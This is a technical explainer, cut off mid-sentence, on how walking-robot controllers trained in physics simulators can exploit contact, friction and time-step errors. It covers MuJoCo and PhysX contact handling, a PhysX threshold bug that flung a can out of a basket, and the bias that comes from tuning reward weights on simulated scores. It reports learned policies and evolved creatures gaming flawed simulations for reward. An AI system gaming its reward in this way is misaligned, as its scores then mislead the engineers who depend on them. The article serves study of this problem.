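# Reward weights tuned in simulation that exploit physics errors and fail on real robots

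## What are reward weights, and what does it mean to exploit a simulator?

Many walking robots use controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Training takes place in a physics simulator, and engineers then transfer the finished controller to the real robot. The reward is usually a sum of measured quantities, such as forward speed, motor torque and body tilt, each multiplied by a number called its weight. Engineers set the weights largely by hand, adjusting them until the simulated robot moves the way they want. But simulators only approximate physics. A controller exploits the simulator when it earns part of its reward from an error in that approximation, and it loses that part of the reward on the real robot.

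### From the policy to the real robot

The policy is the trained controller: a function, nowadays almost always a neural network, from what the robot senses to an action. Its return is the reward it can expect to collect over a whole run. In symbols,

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

where π is the policy, rₜ the reward at time step t, and γ a factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Training is a search for the policy with the highest return. The search takes an enormous number of trials, which is why, as Ha, Lee and colleagues explain in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), researchers commonly train in simulation and transfer the result.

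At each training step, the policy reads the simulated sensors and picks an action, the simulator advances, and a short piece of code computes the reward from the new state. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the actions that brought more reward more likely. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for the MIT Mini Cheetah, a 9 kg four-legged robot, on 4,000 simulated copies at once. They collected 400 million steps, about 92 days of robot time, in under three hours on a single graphics card.

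The action is rarely a torque. In their setup the policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a low-level proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns the target into torque:

τ = Kp (q_target − q) − Kd q̇

Here q is the joint's angle and q̇ is its speed. The first term acts like a spring pulling the joint toward the target, and the second acts like a damper. With gains of 20 and 0.5, a joint at rest 0.1 radian short of its target gets 2 newton-metres of torque.

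The PD controller runs faster than the policy. In *Feedback Control For Cassie With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the policy sent new targets to a two-legged robot's PD controller every 32 milliseconds, while the controller and the physics both ran at 1,000 steps a second during training. Each action therefore covered 32 physics steps. In each step, the simulator calculates accelerations from the torques, gravity and the forces between touching bodies (which a contact solver approximates), then uses them to compute every body's motion over the next millisecond.

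To transfer a policy, someone simply copies the network onto the robot's computer. Margolis and colleagues did no further training on the real Mini Cheetah, whose onboard computer ran the policy 50 times a second. The policy is unchanged, but real motors, a real battery and a real floor replace the PD formula and the physics step. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2026) that motor firmware can also contain hidden filters and limits, which general-purpose simulators leave out.

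### The reward as a weighted sum

At each time step the reward is

rₜ = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

where each rᵢ is a reward term, one measured quantity, and wᵢ is its reward weight. A task term pays for doing the job. A penalty term charges for unwanted motion, such as high torque or jerky actions. The form has lasted. *PACE* (2026), a recent work on four-legged walking, uses it with terms borrowed from earlier papers, so that nobody can put the improvement down to reward engineering. At the small end, *Sim-to-Real* (2018) describes a quadruped called Minitaur that trained on two terms, distance covered minus energy spent, with a single weight of 0.008 on the energy. The researchers never tuned that number, because learning worked across a wide range of values.

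Most rewards are longer. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write rewards for robots and compared them with human-written ones. For walking, they used a twelve-term reward from Margolis and colleagues to train the Unitree Go1, a small commercial quadruped. An asterisk marks a target value.

| Term | Contribution per step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.02 · exp(−(v_x − v_x*)² / 0.25) | Task: match the commanded speed |
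| Turning speed | 0.01 · exp(−(ω_z − ω_z*)² / 0.25) | Task: match the commanded turn |
| Vertical speed | −0.04 · v_z² | Limit bouncing |
| Roll and pitch speed | −0.001 · ‖ω_xy‖² | Limit rocking |
| Body height | −0.6 · (p_z − p_z*)² | Keep the body from sinking |
| Body orientation | −0.1 · ‖g_xy‖² | Keep the trunk level |
| Collision | −0.02 on collision | Keep the robot from striking itself |
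| Joint limits | −0.2 · (angle beyond the limit) | Protect the joints |
| Torque | −2×10⁻⁶ · ‖τ‖² | Spare the motors |
| Joint acceleration | −5×10⁻⁹ · ‖q̈‖² | Smooth the motion |
| Action change | −2×10⁻⁴ · ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² | Avoid jerky commands |
| Foot air time | +0.02 · (time in the air, paid at landing) | Lengthen the steps |

The quantity g_xy contains the x and y components of gravity in the body's own frame, which are zero when the trunk is level. Unlike the other terms, the air-time bonus rewards a style of walking. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) include a similar bonus in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* because, they say, longer steps look better.

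The large differences between the weights are misleading because the terms have different units. Perfect speed tracking adds 0.02 to the reward per step. When twelve joints each apply 10 newton-metres of torque, the penalty is 0.0024, about an eighth of that. If the same joints each accelerate at 500 radians per second squared, the penalty is 0.015, even though acceleration has the smallest weight in the table. A collision has a penalty of 0.02, which cancels the entire forward-speed reward for that step.

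The shape of a reward term matters as well as its weight. A robot that is 0.5 m/s off its commanded speed gets 37 percent of the maximum tracking reward, and one that is 1 m/s off gets about 2 percent. Under a command of 2 m/s, a robot gets almost no tracking reward whether it stands still or does slightly better. That probably explains why training with this reward made little progress when Ma and colleagues fixed the target at 2 m/s from the start, and why the reward is normally used with a schedule that raises the commanded speed during training.

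The policy runs at 50 Hz, so each step lasts 0.02 seconds. Dividing the weights by 0.02 gives round numbers (1 for forward speed, 0.5 for turning, 2 for vertical speed and 30 for height), which suggests that a person chose them by hand. *Visual CPG-RL* (2022), another quadruped paper, lists its weights as multiples of the time step.

All twelve terms use quantities from inside the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards often rely on information a real robot does not have, such as exact collisions. If the simulator misses a collision or gets a torque wrong, the policy trains on the wrong penalty.

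This reward works on the real Go1, though imperfectly. Ma and colleagues set a target of 2 m/s on a five-metre track, and the policies averaged 1.32 m/s and covered 4.17 metres.

### The tuning loop

Ma and colleagues describe the usual procedure for setting such weights as trial and error, in which an engineer trains a policy on the current reward, watches what it does, changes the reward in response, and trains again. For example, Margolis and colleagues added the penalties on height and orientation because their simulated robot sank its body at high speed and leaned into its heading.

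Changing one weight changes which commands the policy follows less accurately. *Visual CPG-RL* gives forward speed four times the weight of sideways speed and six times that of turning, so the policy's accuracy on sideways and turning commands tends to drop first. Researchers often choose their starting weights out of habit. *DeepWalk* (2021), on a two-legged robot, lists weights of 42, 4, 4 and 18, set "manually from experience". Retraining after a change has also become very quick. Rudin and colleagues can train a policy for flat ground in under four minutes, and they list being able to revise the setup more often as one of the benefits.

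The loop never tests the physics, because the same simulator trains the policy, computes the reward and renders the video that the engineer judges. The video doesn't show whether the friction under the feet is plausible, or whether a push came from a motor or from the contact solver. An engineer can repeat the loop a hundred times and end with a calm, natural-looking walk, but still have no evidence about how the return would change under slightly different physics.

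### Telling three failures apart

A reward can encourage the wrong behavior even when the simulator's physics is accurate. The sinking Mini Cheetah is probably an example. Its reward penalized vertical motion of the body but not its height, so the robot could crouch without penalty. A real robot can run in a crouch, so a perfect simulator would presumably have produced the same behavior. A better reward fixed the problem.

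A reality gap, by contrast, is any difference between simulated and real behavior, and a policy doesn't have to benefit from it. Ma and colleagues trained a Go1 robot to balance on a yoga ball. Their simulator treated the ball as solid and rigid, while the real one was hollow, bouncy and soft. Despite this large error, the policy stayed up for an average of 15.4 seconds on the real ball, compared with 10.7 in simulation. The comparison is loose, because the simulated trials varied the physics widely and added disturbances, and in the lab a person held the robot on a horizontal tether. Still, nothing in it suggests that the policy was exploiting the simulated ball's rigidity.

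Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the absolute difference between a policy's results in simulation and on the real robot. They distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments and isn't specific to any one policy. Because the performance gap is an absolute value, a policy that does better on hardware than in simulation can have the same gap as one that does much worse.

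In a physics exploit, the policy's simulated return depends on a physics artifact, meaning motion or force that the real system would not produce, and the return falls when the artifact is removed. The classic examples come from computer graphics. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims presented simulated animals he had bred to swim, walk and jump, along with outtakes of some that cheated in unexpected ways. In some runs, the simulator had a bug in its conservation of momentum, and creatures evolved paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves.

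This suggests a working test. Call the training simulator M, and let M′ be the same simulator with one artifact corrected. Run the same policy in both and compute

J_M(π) − J_M′(π)

Everything else stays fixed, including the network's parameters, the reward weights, the commands and the starting poses. A clearly positive difference points to an exploit. If the difference is near zero, the robot may still fall over on hardware, but this artifact was not inflating its score. For the self-hitting creature, the correction would be to conserve momentum properly. Each blow and its recoil would then cancel, and the creature should lose the speed it gained by hitting itself. Retraining before the comparison would invalidate it, because it would test whether some good policy exists without the artifact.

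The test can give a false positive for a brittle policy, one that fits a single friction value very closely. Such a policy may perform poorly at any other value, so its return can fall when the error is corrected even if the error never helped it. An easy control is to shift the parameter by the same amount in the opposite direction, further from the true value. A merely brittle policy should do worse there too, while an exploiting one should do about as well as before or better.

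The same simulator error can also be harmless to one policy and exploited by another. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a real battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the torque the motors can deliver, and that simulators rarely model this. Adding a realistic battery to the simulator would not affect a slow walking policy that never needs full torque, but it would considerably slow a sprinting policy that relies on more torque than a real battery could supply.

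A fall on hardware is hard to classify without the test. Ma and colleagues also tried a reward that a language model had written without any safety instructions. It rewarded forward speed and penalized only changes in action and body rotation. The policy reached 1.83 m/s in simulation, faster than the 1.70 m/s of a policy whose reward took safety into account, but its gait dragged three feet and a hip along the ground. When the policy ran on the real robot, the robot fell on its face at the starting line. Ma and colleagues say the policy exploited the simulation, and they may be right, since dragging a hip at that speed could well depend on unrealistic friction. But the reward didn't penalize dragging, so the cause could equally be a bad reward under decent physics. Their comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it changed the reward but not the physics.

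### Evolved robots in the 1990s

The problem is older than deep learning. Sims used no reward weights and scored each creature on one measure, such as distance travelled. He kept the top fifth of a population of typically 300 and replaced the rest with mutated and recombined offspring, for 50 to 100 generations. He concluded that evolution would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error, and remarked that this was an amusing way to debug a simulator but not necessarily a practical one. He also screened out creatures whose parts stayed stuck inside one another. Tall creatures could gain speed by falling over, which exploited the scoring rather than a physics error, so he let each walker collapse and settle before scoring it.

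Sims's creatures only had to work in simulation, but in 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested evolved controllers on a real robot in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They built a simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, and fitted it carefully to measurements. They then evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or seek a lamp, with no noise, the noise level they had measured on the robot, or double that level. Five runs of each combination produced 30 controllers. They ran these on the real Khepera and scored by eye, out of 10, how closely its behavior matched the simulation.

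The average match was highest with measured noise. For obstacle avoidance, it was 6.2 with no noise, 8 with measured noise and 6.8 with double the measured noise; for light seeking, the corresponding averages were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. These averages are rough because each comes from five runs that the experimenters scored subjectively, but two individual controllers show the mechanism clearly.

One controller from the noiseless simulator scored well by circling the arena forever, making every turn exactly ninety degrees. Real wheels never repeat a turn exactly, so the real robot drifted off the circuit. It then ran into things because its network was blind on one side.

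The other came from the simulator with double noise, and it relied on the extra noise. It steered by two light sensors, one on each side, placed so that both were only just lit when the robot faced the lamp. Neither reading was then high enough to drive the robot forward, but in the simulator random noise kept pushing both over the threshold at once, and the robot advanced. On the real Khepera, which had quieter sensors, it jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Jakobi and colleagues gave it 7 out of 10 for its behavior in simulation and 2 out of 10 for how well that behavior matched reality.

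## Which errors in simulated contact can a policy use?

A walking robot moves by pushing on the floor, so nearly everything a locomotion reward encourages depends on the simulated forces between the feet and the floor. Grippers also depend on contact forces. Aljalbout and colleagues count inaccurate contact among the main reasons simulated and real motion differ. Real surfaces deform, and their friction changes with sliding speed, but simulators use simpler rules to save computing time. Each simplification produces its own kind of artifact, and some artifacts can increase a policy's reward far more than others.

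### How an engine handles a contact

The physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes motion. When two bodies come close, the engine goes through four stages in every time step.

It starts with collision detection. The engine represents each body by simple shapes and calculates the distance between them, along with the contact normal, the direction in which they would have to separate. A negative distance means penetration. The engine then computes the normal force, which is the push along that direction. Next it limits the friction force, usually by Coulomb's law:

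|f_t| ≤ μ f_n

Here f_t is the sideways friction force, f_n the normal force and μ the friction coefficient. A foot sticks while the friction required to hold it in place stays under the limit μf_n, and slides otherwise. Finally, the engine turns the forces into new velocities and moves each body by its velocity multiplied by the time step.

Real solids deform slightly when they press on each other. Rigid simulated shapes can't deform, so they overlap instead, and the engine needs a rule for removing the overlap. Two widely used engines, MuJoCo and NVIDIA's PhysX, use quite different rules.

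MuJoCo treats a contact as a soft constraint, one that always yields somewhat under load. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's manual, defends this on the ground that all real materials yield too, and that designers usually make the touching parts of a robot soft. For a single contact direction, the modeling chapter of the MuJoCo manual gives the approximate equation

a + d (b v + k r) = (1 − d) a₀

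where a is the actual acceleration, a₀ the acceleration there would be without the contact force, v the velocity and r the distance between the surfaces. The constants k and b are the stiffness and damping of a virtual spring. The number d, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the contact. At d = 1 the bodies would follow the spring exactly, whatever the load. MuJoCo caps d at 0.9999, so a fraction of the load always gets through.

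The same chapter gives the depth of the overlap at rest as a₀(1 − d)T² for constant d and critical damping, where T is a time constant that sets how quickly the overlap disappears. By default, T is 0.02 seconds and d is between 0.9 and 0.95. A body resting on the floor under its own weight has an a₀ of 9.8 m/s², so it sinks in by 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres, whatever its mass.

PhysX treats contacts as hard. It pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum depenetration speed that the user can set, as explained in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of simulated robot benchmarks. According to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*, part of the PhysX manual, the solver first runs several position iterations (four by default), which add the overlap to the velocity equation so that the bodies move apart. It then runs one or more velocity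 iterations without that addition and carries the resulting velocity into the next step. In principle, the correction moves the bodies without leaving them extra momentum.

NVIDIA warns that a body's reported velocity may not match the distance it moved during the step. A reward term based on distance covered will therefore count motion from depenetration, which a term based on reported velocity can miss.

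The speed cap involves a trade-off. For a similar setting in the game engine Unity, the *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity* page warns that very large values can cause instability, while very small ones may fail to separate the bodies. Limiting the contact impulse instead can allow deeper penetration and even let bodies pass through each other, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*.

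Legged robots are mostly trained with hard contact models. In *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues found that most recent locomotion papers use Isaac Lab, which runs on PhysX. They caution that such trends reflect how easy the workflow is to set up, and not necessarily which simulator is most realistic.

### Penetration and creep

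When an engine pushes two overlapping bodies apart too fast, they gain energy that no motor supplied. A policy rewarded for speed or height could use that energy, and a penalty on motor torque would not cover it. The policy must first create the overlap, for example by driving a leg into the floor too hard for the solver to stop it in one step. In MuJoCo with default settings, a resting foot sinks only a fraction of a millimetre into the floor, so it can gain little energy this way.

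Some simulations make deep overlaps easier. PhysX has "kinematic" bodies, which follow a prescribed path whatever forces act on them, and NVIDIA notes that they can press an ordinary object deep into another. A policy can also earn reward from overlap without any push, when a part reaches its target by passing through an obstacle, as happens in assembly training.

Creep is a slower artifact. In MuJoCo's more accurate friction model, the virtual spring has no stiffness in the sideways directions, only damping. A foot under a steady sideways load therefore never quite stops. Setting a and k to zero in the equation above gives its speed:

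v = (1 − d) a₀ / (d b)

With the default settings, b is about 105 per second and d is 0.9. A sideways load that would accelerate the foot at 5 m/s² without friction then makes it creep at roughly 5 millimetres per second, even though the load is well within the friction limit. That is less than 2 millimetres over a stance of 0.3 seconds, so a walking policy gains almost nothing. A robot that stands still for a minute could drift 30 centimetres without lifting a foot, which might help if the policy is rewarded for changing position slowly and penalized for stepping. In grasping, creep more often hurts, because the object slides out of the fingers.

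The MuJoCo manual calls this creep "slow slippage" and says it is deliberate, because without it the engine could not compute forces from a given motion. An optional pass called NoSlip suppresses the creep, but the manual says the pass sometimes causes instabilities where many contacts interact.

### Friction in the wrong amount or direction

A friction coefficient that is too high is the simplest of these errors and probably one of the most useful to a locomotion policy. On flat ground, with the feet carrying just the robot's weight, friction can accelerate the robot by at most the coefficient times gravitational acceleration. A robot running at 2 m/s can therefore stop in 20 centimetres if the coefficient is 1, but needs 41 centimetres if it is 0.5. A policy trained in simulation with a coefficient of 1 can learn to brake and push off twice as hard as a real floor with a coefficient of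 0.5 allows, and the robot's feet will slide when it tries this on that floor.

It is easy to set contact friction incorrectly in MuJoCo. When two bodies with different friction coefficients touch, the engine uses the larger coefficient unless the user has given one body priority. If an engineer measures a slippery floor and lowers its coefficient from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the foot's at 1, the contact still has a coefficient of 1.

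The friction available in simulation can also depend on the direction of the force. Coulomb's limit allows the same friction in every direction, so the permitted sideways forces fill a circle, and with the normal force they form a cone. By default, MuJoCo replaces the cone with a four-sided pyramid that fits inside it. Genesis, another engine, also uses a pyramid inside the cone. Seen from above, a four-sided pyramid is a square with its corners on the circle, so a foot gets the full friction toward a corner but only 71 percent of it halfway between two corners.

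The pyramid therefore never gives a policy extra grip, but it does make sliding easier along the weak directions. A policy that drags a foot or pushes a box could learn to do so in those directions, where it meets 29 percent less resistance. The manual recommends trying the round cone, which it describes as closer to physical reality, though it can be slower to compute.

A square drawn around the circle would be more dangerous, because a foot pushing diagonally would get 41 percent more friction than Coulomb's law allows, and a policy could use it for harder turns. This would happen if an engine applied the full limit separately along two perpendicular axes. The older of PhysX's two solvers processes the two axes separately, but NVIDIA mentions only that this can cause asymmetries when a contact changes between sticking and sliding. NVIDIA says the newer solver avoids the problem by working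 with the combined force. Brown and colleagues also report signs of unrealistic friction and inaccurate sliding in engines such as Bullet and ODE, which use a related hard-contact method.

### Energy from coarse time steps

The time step can create energy even when the force law is right. Take a toy example: a 1 kg mass lands on a contact spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m and no damping. The simulation uses explicit Euler integration, the simplest method, which computes the next position and velocity entirely from the old ones:

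x_new = x + h v
v_new = v − h (k/m) x

Here x is the position relative to the surface, h the time step and m the mass. The energy is ½kx² + ½mv². Inserting the new values and expanding, the cross terms cancel, and what remains is

E_new = E (1 + h² k/m)

With a step of 1 millisecond, h²k/m is 0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.1, so the mass's energy grows by 10 percent in every step of contact. Contact lasts 11 steps. If gravity during contact is ignored, the mass leaves with about 2.7 times the energy it arrived with, so a mass dropped from 10 centimetres bounces to 27 centimetres. Shortening the step to 0.1 milliseconds cuts the gain per step to 0.1 percent, but contact then takes about 100 steps, so each bounce still adds about 10 percent.

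A hopping policy could draw energy from such a floor and reach high speeds with low motor torque, which would improve both the task term and the torque penalty.

Modern engines don't use this scheme for stiff contacts, and they have safeguards. MuJoCo requires the contact's time constant to be at least twice the time step, since a shorter one can make the simulation unstable. When Zhou and colleagues switched that check off in a test scene with 4-millisecond steps, time constants of 4 and 1 milliseconds made the simulation diverge. A policy can't exploit a diverging simulation, and an engineer notices it at once. Settings just short of divergence are probably easier to exploit, because a small energy gain per bounce can look like a springy gait.

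### Wrong contact reports

Some reward terms depend directly on the engine's list of contacts. The Go1 reward described earlier has two such terms: the bonus for time in the air and the penalty for collisions. If the engine misses a contact, the policy gets too large a bonus or too small a penalty.

The reward a policy can gain from these errors varies widely. If the engine misses a foot's contact with the floor for 0.3 seconds, the air-time bonus counts that time as flight and adds 0.006 to the reward. Perfect speed tracking earns 0.30 over the same 15 policy steps, so the policy has little to gain from the error at that weight. A missed collision adds far more, because it saves the policy 0.02 in every step. An engineer who raises the air-time weight to get longer strides also increases the reward for a missed foot contact.

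Both MuJoCo and PhysX can drop contacts when too many occur at once. MuJoCo sets aside a fixed amount of memory, and if there are too many contacts to fit, it prints a warning and continues without the rest. PhysX handles at most 32 groups of friction contacts between two shapes and ignores the rest. A policy could in principle benefit from tangling its limbs until contacts go missing, and MuJoCo's warning is easy to overlook in a run with thousands of robots.

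Engines can also report contacts that don't exist. The most detailed evidence for this comes from the audit by Zhou and colleagues.

### How PhysX threw a can out of a basket

Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step of a simulated benchmark and flags objects that suddenly move faster than gravity or the robot could make them. They applied it to RoboTwin 2.0, a set of two-armed robot tasks simulated in PhysX with 4-millisecond steps. In one episode, the policy LingBot-VA lowers a 10-gram can into a basket and lets go. Within a single step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s with no part of the robot touching it. The can flies away, and the benchmark records a failure. A camera can't show what launched the can because the jump happens between two frames.

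In the recordings, PhysX computed a deep overlap between the can and the thin basket wall, with a median of 21.5 millimetres across 99 such events in this task. But in the events where Zhou and colleagues traced the shapes involved, the shapes were a median of 15 millimetres apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 millimetre during the step.

The cause was a fixed number in the collision code. To find the closest points of two shapes, PhysX builds small triangles, and it discards those that are too thin to be useful. Version 5.3.1 discarded a triangle with corners a, b and c when

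|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, so it shrinks with the fourth power of its size. A well-shaped right triangle with sides of 1.8 centimetres comes to 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ and already fails the test. Small pieces of a basket wall produce such triangles. The search then stops early, with points that aren't the closest, and PhysX measures the distance from the wrong face of a piece. It reports an overlap equal to the real gap plus the thickness of the piece.

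The solver then removes this overlap within the step. Moving a body 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 m/s, close to the change of 4.36 m/s that Zhou and colleagues measured.

To confirm what decided an episode, SimuGuard has to repeat it exactly. It rebuilds the scene from its random seed and reapplies the recorded motor commands from the first physics step. Restoring a state saved just before the event is not exact, because PhysX keeps internal contact data that it cannot restore, and the new trajectory drifts by millimetres to centimetres. SimuGuard also restores anything the benchmark's own code changed between steps, and the commanded gripper opening, which the success check reads. In replays of 96 failed episodes, totalling 2.42 million steps, every recorded value matched. SimuGuard can then change one setting shortly before the event and attribute any difference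 in the outcome to that change.

A separate stress test shows how each engine responds to actual overlap. With no robot present, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at rest in 300 positions in and around the basket wall and floor, most with an overlap at least 5 millimetres deep. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Thrown | Median exit speed | Median distance |
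|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, depenetration capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, depenetration capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default time constant (20 ms) | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

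More solver iterations, which should improve accuracy, nearly doubled the exit speed. In PhysX, only the speed cap helped. MuJoCo's soft contacts were much gentler by default, but stiffening them brought much of the problem back. With the benchmark's settings, PhysX released overlaps of less than 10 millimetres at a median of 0.13 m/s and deeper ones at 9.4 m/s. If that holds for other shapes, a foot that sinks in by a few millimetres gets no useful kick, so a policy would need to force an overlap of a centimetre or more.

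Zhou and colleagues made a small repair, replacing the threshold with the one from PhysX 5.4.0, which is 2⁻⁴⁶. When they recomputed 24 recorded contacts, all 20 false ones disappeared and the 4 real ones kept their depth. LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on five container tasks, compared with 89 before, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, it succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes, compared with 721 before.

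The artifact reduced these policies' performance, and they had not learned to exploit it. The test from the previous section gives 89 − 98, or −9 points, whereas an exploit would give a positive number. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations, which involve no learned policy, failed in the same way.

Even so, in the original evaluation, 19 of LingBot-VA's successful episodes on these tasks contained an artifact. Sixteen of these were in the can task, where a can that flies up may fall back into the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 19 episodes with the depenetration speed capped around the artifact, 10 became failures. The same cap changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without an artifact, so the policy probably succeeded because of the solver in about ten cases. Those successes were luck, but a learning algorithm trained on those episodes would have rewarded the actions that led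 to the artifact.

The audit also found an artifact that looks more useful to a policy. On RoboLab, another PhysX benchmark, objects sometimes stuck to a gripper after it had opened, and in one episode a plate rose 10 centimetres while touching a single finger. A policy rewarded for lifting could learn to rely on this. The two policies that Zhou and colleagues tested there apparently did not, since leaving out the flagged episodes slightly raised both success rates.

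The new threshold does not make depenetration safe in general. In another PhysX test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and the two overlapped by 32 millimetres. The light cube shot out at 63 m/s, almost five times the speed that free fall could produce. The repaired engine gave the same result because this overlap was real. MuJoCo handled the same scene without an error. A policy that can press a heavy part of the robot onto a light object could still gain energy this way.

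## Why does tuning in simulation select for these errors?

Most policies would gain nothing from a simulator's contact errors, but a few score higher because of them, and tuning keeps the high scorers. Training searches for the policy with the highest return under one set of reward weights, and the engineer then searches for the weights that give the best trained policy. Both searches compare scores measured in the simulator, so both favor candidates whose scores its errors raise.

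### The bias from choosing on a sample

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, work out the effect for training. They treat the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, as random, because nobody knows the real values exactly. Write ξ for one set of values and J(π, ξ) for the return of policy π in that simulator. The ideal target is the average over all plausible simulators:

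J(π) = E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ]

Training can only use a sample of n simulators, so it maximizes the sample average:

Ĵₙ(π) = (1/n) Σ J(π, ξᵢ)

An ordinary simulator with one fixed set of parameters is the case n = 1.

For a policy fixed in advance, Ĵₙ is an unbiased estimate of the return, because its average over possible samples is J(π). It becomes biased when the same sample is also used to choose which policy to keep. The proof has three steps.

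1. In any one sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy: max Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(π).
2. Averaging both sides over all possible samples preserves the inequality, and the right side becomes J(π). So E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ J(π).
3. Step 2 holds for every policy, including the truly best one. So E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ max J.

The simulation optimization bias is the difference between the two sides of the last line. It is zero only if the truly best policy also scores highest in every sample. The policy selected in training can't be better than the truly best one, so on average its score is too high by at least the bias.

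Suppose, for example, that the floor is equally likely to be grippy or slippery. Policy A sprints and returns 11 on the grippy floor and 5 on the slippery one. Policy B is cautious and returns 7 on both. A is better, with an average of 8. With one sampled simulator, half of engineers get the grippy floor and pick A at a score of 11, and the rest get the slippery floor and pick B at 7. The average winning score is 9, which exceeds A's true average by a bias of 1. With two sampled simulators, the average winning score falls to 8.5 and the bias to 0.5.

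Tuning on more simulators never increases the bias. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the average of its n + 1 scores when each simulator is left out in turn. A single policy chosen for all of these subsets can't score higher on average than the best policy for each subset. But the bias may fall slowly. In a toy problem from Muratore and colleagues, a person strapped into a catapult adjusts the spring to fly as low as possible, without knowing whether the planet is Mars or Venus. After 30 sampled launches, the bias was still about 0.9 metres.

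Nobody can compute the bias directly for a real robot, because it depends on the unknown best policy. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity. They train a candidate policy on one sample of simulators, then train several reference policies on fresh samples, and compare the candidate with each reference on that reference's own simulators. If the references do much better there, the candidate has overfit its sample, and they repeat the procedure with more simulators. This takes a lot of computation, because most of the training goes into policies that will never run on the robot.

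### An error that every simulator shares

The derivation compares the winning score with J, which is an average over simulators. The robot doesn't appear in it. For the chosen policy π̂, the full overestimate has two parts:

Ĵₙ(π̂) − J_real(π̂) = [Ĵₙ(π̂) − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J_real(π̂)]

Adding simulators shrinks the first bracket but not the second, which contains whatever all the simulators get wrong in the same way. Suppose that in the example above neither simulator models the drop in battery voltage under load, and that on a real battery the sprinting policy A would average 4 while B would still get 7. With unlimited samples, the simulation optimization bias is zero, but training still picks A, with a score of 8. That is twice what A would earn on the robot, where B would do better.

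Many of the contact artifacts described earlier belong in the second bracket. If every sampled simulator runs the same engine with the same solver, changing the masses and friction coefficients does not remove the solver's errors. Muratore and colleagues state that their method requires the real system to lie within the range of simulators it samples from, which nobody can guarantee for real hardware.

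Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two laboratory devices. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its center, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator, with the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation. On hardware they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Policies trained across varied simulators mostly transferred, but every policy lost more performance on hardware with the pole than with the ball. Muratore and colleagues suspect this was due to effects missing from their model, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

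The bias would lead to failures like these, but without rerunning the same policies in a corrected simulator, we can't conclude that they were exploiting physics errors.

### Choosing weights is a second search

Weight tuning adds an outer search around the training run. In symbols,

w* = argmax_w S(π_w), where π_w = argmax_π J_sim(π; w)

For each weight setting w, training produces a policy π_w, and the engineer keeps the setting whose policy has the best score S. S must be defined the same way for every setting, as speed, fall rate or an overall impression of the video would be. The return can't serve as S because it depends on the weights. Halving all the penalty weights would raise a policy's return even if its behavior hadn't changed.

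Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, use the same two-level structure, but their outer search varies the range of simulated physics instead of the reward weights. They compute the outer score from trials on the real robot. The inner search can still produce a policy that depends on a simulator error, but that policy will do badly in those trials. When engineers tune weights in simulation, the same error can raise the score at both levels.

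*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *DrEureka* and related methods have a language model write the rewards, but they still select among them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods, describes a run of *DrEureka*'s predecessor, Eureka, in which the model wrote eight rewards for a simulated button-pressing task. The best policy succeeded 89 percent of the time and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the reward that produced the best policy and had the model revise it. Later rounds in these methods mainly adjust coefficients, so they amount to automated weight tuning.

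The size of the outer effect is easy to calculate in an idealized case. Suppose the engineer tries n weight settings that would all do equally well on the real robot, and that each simulated score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with an average of zero. The winner is then simply the setting with the luckiest error. Its expected error, in standard deviations, is

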